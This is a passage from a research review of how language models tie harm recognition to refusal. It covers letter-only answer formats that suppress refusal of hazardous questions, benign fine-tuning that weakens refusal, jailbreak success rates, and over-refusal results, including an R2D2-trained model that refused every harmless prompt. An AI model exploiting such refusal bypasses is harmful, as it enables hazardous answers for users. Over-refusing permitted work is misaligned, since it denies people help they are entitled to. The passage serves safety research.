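Rodríguez and colleagues changed what a model could do, and restricting what it may write has a similar effect. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) rewrote multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge as open questions. Llama-3.1-8B refused some of the open questions in most of ten attempts, but almost never refused the same questions when it had to reply with a single letter. The letter-only requirement was decisive, since much of the refusal remained when the questions were multiple choice without it.

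A test that accepts only a letter as an answer leaves a model little room to refuse. In Llama, the internal refusal signal was also weaker in this format. For questions that the model usually refused, the cosine between its activations and the refusal direction was about 0.11 in the open version and 0.035 in the letter version, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. Qwen3-8B refused far fewer questions, and its cosines were near zero in both versions, so the evidence from that model is weak.

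Epifantsev and colleagues argue that choosing a letter competes with refusing. They switched off the ten attention heads in Llama (the units that move information between tokens) that most favoured answer letters. The probability of a reply opening with "I", their measure of refusal, rose from under 1% to about 5%, while switching off random heads had little effect. The correct letter still had a probability of about 64%, so most of the suppression of refusal remained.

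The order of the layers also limits this explanation. The refusal signal was already low at layer 11, before the model settled on a letter at layers 15 to 18, and these heads were later still, in layers 24 to 31. The instruction must therefore have weakened the refusal signal before the competition for the first word of the reply began.

The experiment doesn't show whether the harm signal was still present in the letter version. The refusal direction came from comparing prompts that the model refused with prompts that it answered, so it probably also reflects harmfulness to some extent. The model may have represented the letter version as less harmful, or it may have represented the harm without starting to refuse. Measuring a separate harm direction at the end of the question in both versions would help distinguish these possibilities.

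The result also makes Zhao and colleagues' reply inversion test harder to interpret, because that test allows only "Certainly" or "No" as an answer. If a restricted format weakens the refusal signal, harm and refusal may be related differently in the test than in ordinary conversation.

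## Training that strengthens the link between recognising harm and refusing

If a model's sense of harm feeds its decision to refuse, training should be able to make refusal depend on that sense more or less strongly. In a simple version of the sequence account,

refusal signal = *k* × harm score + noise

where *k* is the strength of the link, and the model refuses when the signal passes a threshold. Suppose the harm scores of harmful and harmless requests average 3 standard deviations apart, and the noise has the same spread as the scores within each group. The refusal signals are then 3*k*/√(*k*² + 1) standard deviations apart. With *k* = 0.5 and a threshold halfway between the groups, the model gets 25% of each kind of request wrong. With *k* = 2 it gets 9% wrong, although its harm scores haven't changed.

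On a single axis there is no *k* to change, but training could still increase the separation along the axis. An increase from 1.3 to 2.7 would lower the error rates by the same amount. Better behaviour after training is therefore weak evidence for a link unless the harm scores stay the same while refusal changes.

### How ordinary training weakens the link

Developers often fine-tune chat models on harmless examples, and some of these models then refuse fewer harmful requests. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside the models. They trained probes to separate harmful from harmless requests in eight chat models, at the last token of the request and the last token of the template. They then applied the probes unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions of these models. In 84 of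 the versions, the share of harmful requests the model answered had risen by at least 10 percentage points.

Measured at the request, the separation between harmful and harmless requests was 97% to 113% of its original size in all 138 versions. Measured at the end of the template, it fell to a median of 38% of its original size in the versions with weakened refusal, compared with 87% in the others. For example, after training on general instructions, Llama-3.1-8B began to plan a robbery when asked how to rob a bank. The reading for this request at the end of the template had fallen from 1.02 to 0.52, on a scale where the average harmless request scores 0 and the average harmful one scores 1. After training on school mathematics, the model still refused the request, and the reading was 1.01.

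Only the harmful requests moved. This looks more like a smaller *k* than a higher threshold, because a higher threshold would have shifted the harmless requests by the same amount.

As with the blank image, a later estimate of harm could have changed instead, but the template reading seems to follow the inclination to refuse more than it follows harm. In the original models, it flagged 47% to 83% of a set of harmless but alarming requests, which chat models tend to refuse. The reading at the request flagged 1% to 6% of them.

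The reading at the request flagged only 27% to 51% of harmful requests from unfamiliar collections, so its near-perfect results elsewhere partly reflect where the prompts came from. On unfamiliar prompts, the versions with weakened refusal kept 84% of the separation at the request and 46% at the end of the template. This difference is smaller than on familiar prompts but still clear.

Cao and colleagues also ran a control probe for request length. Its separation at the template's last token fell to 72% where refusal had survived and 58% where it had weakened, so fine-tuning disturbs that token in general. The harm reading fell much further when refusal weakened. The experiment doesn't show that this fall caused the extra compliance, and Cao and colleagues don't claim that it did.

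### Copying the safety judgement into the decision to answer

In *LLM-VA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to strengthen the link by editing a model's weights. They fitted two linear classifiers to the output of each attention and MLP block in twelve open models. One classifier separated harmless from harmful requests, giving a "safe" direction, and the other separated answered from refused requests, giving an "answer" direction. The two directions were nearly perpendicular throughout the models, and the researchers concluded that models judge whether a request is safe independently of deciding whether to answer it.

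That doesn't follow, because *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* describes directions that are perpendicular but linked. The prompts may also have widened the angle. The harmless ones came from a test set for over-refusal, so failures were probably common. In the toy model with separate harm and refusal entries, the angle between the two contrasts is 0 degrees in a sample of only successes and 180 degrees in a sample of only failures. An angle of 90 degrees therefore depends partly on the mix of the two in the sample.

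The edit itself is simple. Let *x* be the input to a block's last weight matrix *W*, written as a row, so that the block adds *xW* to the residual stream. It then adds *xWa* along the answer direction and *xWb* along the safe direction. The edited matrix is

*W*(new) = *W* + (*sWb* − *Wa*)*a*′

where *s* allows for the different spreads of the two scores. Because *a* has length 1, multiplying the new matrix by *a* gives

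*Wa* + *sWb* − *Wa* = *sWb*

The edit replaces the block's contribution to the answer direction, *a*, with *s* times its contribution to the safety direction, *b*. If a block contributes −3 to "safe" and +1 to "answer" for some request, then with *s* = 1 it contributes −3 to both after the edit. The edit doesn't change the block's output in directions perpendicular to *a*, and since *b* is nearly perpendicular to *a*, it hardly changes the safety contribution. Within a single block, the edit therefore comes close to changing only *k*.

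Zhang and colleagues edited dozens of blocks in each model. Each edit changes the input to later blocks, so they refitted the directions and repeated the procedure for up to 30 rounds. They used separate prompts to decide when to stop.

On average, harmful compliance fell by 18.5 percentage points and over-refusal by 22. A shift in the refusal threshold alone would have lowered one and raised the other. Llama-3.1-8B originally answered 7% of the harmful requests and refused 53% of the harmless ones, and the edit mainly reduced its over-refusal. Mistral-7B originally answered 81% of the harmful requests and refused 29% of the harmless ones, and the edit mainly reduced its harmful compliance. The models kept 96% of their scores on six other tasks, and 92% on mathematics.

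The F1 score, which combines both kinds of error, rose from 0.56 to 0.77. The starting score was below the 0.67 that a model would get by answering every request in this balanced test. The researchers had deliberately chosen prompts that models handled badly.

When the edit was repeated with random directions perpendicular to the fitted ones, F1 was about 25% lower, roughly back at the level of the unedited models, so the improvement depends on the particular directions. It is less clear that the safe direction represents safety. The harmful prompts came from different collections than the harmless ones, and the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts, so a direction that encoded the source of a prompt would also have reduced both errors. Results on five unfamiliar collections were uneven, both for this method and for the methods it was compared with. All the results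 come from single runs, with 50 test prompts per collection.

### Training both signals together

*HARC*, whose name stands for "harmfulness-and-refusal coupling", uses ordinary training instead of a formula. For each prompt, let *p* be the cosine between the activation at the last request token and the harm direction, and *q* the cosine between the activation at the last template token and the refusal direction. The penalty for a harmful prompt is

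max(0, 0.5 − *p*) + max(0, 0.5 − *q*)

and for a harmless one it is max(0, *p*) + max(0, *q*). A harmful prompt with *p* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.1 incurs a penalty of 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, which disappears once both reach 0.5. A matching penalty applies to the reply, using its average activation over the first 32 tokens and directions computed from replies. Two more terms train the model to write refusals to harmful prompts and to keep its predictions on harmless prompts close to the original model's.

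Despite the method's name, this penalty doesn't make refusal depend on recognised harm. Each term pulls one signal towards the dataset label, so the push on *q* is the same whether *p* is 0.1 or 0.4. A model could satisfy the objective by improving two unconnected systems separately. After training, the cosine similarity between the harm and refusal directions was much higher in the trained layers and the layers after them. This shows that training changed the geometry, but not that one signal gained more influence over the other.

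The behavioural results are good. In the table, "imitation only" means fine-tuning on the same prompts without the coupling penalties. The first column of results shows a language model's ratings of how harmful the replies to four kinds of jailbreak were, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. CoCoNot is another test of over-refusal, and ability is the average score on five tests.

| Model and training | Jailbreak harm | XSTest refused | CoCoNot refused | Ability |
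|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 0.430 | 10.9% | 7.4% | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation only | 0.157 | 23.9% | 27.5% | 64.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HARC | 0.092 | 3.5% | 8.1% | 67.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 0.632 | 9.1% | 9.4% | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, imitation only | 0.257 | 33.9% | 40.9% | 63.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HARC | 0.133 | 2.6% | 4.2% | 71.7 |

A rival method, RepBend, reached an even lower jailbreak score in Llama, 0.078, but that model refused 88% of the harmless XSTest prompts.

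The imitation-only model is the most useful control because it was trained on the same prompts. However, it lacked both the coupling penalties and the term that kept predictions on harmless prompts close to the original model's. That term could explain much of the difference in ability and over-refusal, so this comparison can't isolate the penalties' effect. The penalties probably contributed something, since staying close to the original model would not by itself cut over-refusal on XSTest from 10.9% to 3.5%. They also push harmless prompts away from both directions, which could plausibly explain the fall. Applying them only to the prompt or only to the reply reduced jailbreak harm about as much as applying them to both, but over-refusal was lowest with both.

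The benefit was much smaller for one kind of jailbreak, which the original models barely represented as harmful while processing the request. Its score fell from 0.35 to 0.29 in Llama and from 0.42 to 0.34 in Qwen, while the average for the other three kinds fell from 0.46 to 0.03 in Llama and from 0.70 to 0.06 in Qwen. The sequence account predicts this, because a stronger link can't help if there is little harm signal to pass on. But a sharper single axis would also help little against this jailbreak, and imitation alone made its scores worse.

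### Harm registered during the reply

*HARC* also examined the original models while they were writing harmful replies. Some jailbreaks had lowered the harm signal at the request, so the model started to answer. As it wrote, the signal rose to about the level seen in other harmful replies, yet the model continued. *HARC* explains this by suggesting that the signal rises too late, after the prompt has already led the model to comply.

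Harmful replies should score high on the reply's harm direction whatever the request looked like, because that direction came from comparing harmful with harmless replies. It is more informative that the writing continued, because a signal that strongly affects whether a reply begins seems to have much less effect once the reply is under way. The refusal signal was also high during these replies. A measure of the decision to refuse should be low while a model is complying, so the reply's "refusal" direction must measure something else, perhaps an inclination to refuse that no longer controls the output.

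At layer 27, the cosine between the reply's harm and refusal directions was 0.27 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen, so Qwen's directions were much closer to a single axis. Even so, Qwen's jailbreak scores fell by more after the training. If the method worked by closing a gap between the two directions, we might expect it to help less in Qwen, where the gap was already smaller.

*Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* (2026) tests a training penalty that applies when a probe detects harm in a model's output. The models had no working refusal mechanism. With a fixed probe, they mostly kept writing harmful replies. Their activations had moved across the probe's cut-off, but a new probe could still easily detect harm. When the probe was repeatedly retrained during fine-tuning, harmful compliance fell substantially. *HARC* partly guards against the same problem by recomputing its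 directions every 200 training steps.

With the retrained probes, the models seldom refused harmful requests outright. They interpreted them in a harmless way or changed the subject, so training on a harm signal can make replies safer without strengthening the link to explicit refusal.

### High coupling in a model that refuses everything

Two studies followed the base model Mistral-7B through supervised fine-tuning on ordinary conversations and through R2D2, which trains a model to refuse a pool of adversarial prompts that the training program keeps updating. *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry* (Lan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracked refusal but not its link to harm recognition. The table gives the success rate of a fixed set of adversarial prompts and the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model refused.

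| Training step | R2D2: attacks succeeded | R2D2: harmless refused | Supervised: attacks succeeded | Supervised: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 100% | 50.5% | 6.4% |
| 100 | 0% | 100% | 57.0% | 8.0% |
| 250 | 3.5% | 66.4% | 58.8% | 7.6% |
| 500 | 25.0% | 22.8% | 57.8% | 7.6% |

The early R2D2 models were safe only because they refused everything. As they became useful again, they became easier to attack. New adversarial prompts written for each version succeeded 41.5% of the time at step 250 and 61.3% at step 500. The direction that best controlled refusal moved from a late layer to an early one after step 100. When Lan and colleagues intervened on it in the later models, refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together.

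The other study measured harm signals, refusal signals and how closely the two were coupled. Coupling was high early in R2D2 training, when the model refused safe prompts and had lost most of its usefulness. Coupling fell later, as usefulness partly recovered and attacks began to succeed. The model trained with supervised fine-tuning also ended with low coupling, but it was much less robust than the R2D2 model.

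High coupling therefore accompanied extreme over-refusal in this model, whereas the models trained with *HARC* had higher coupling and, on XSTest, less over-refusal. These results are compatible if we distinguish how closely the harm and refusal directions align from how strongly harm recognition affects refusal. If a model refuses every request, its refusals don't depend on its harm score, however closely the two directions align. To estimate *k*, researchers would have to add the same amount of the harm direction before and after training and compare how much the refusal signal rises.
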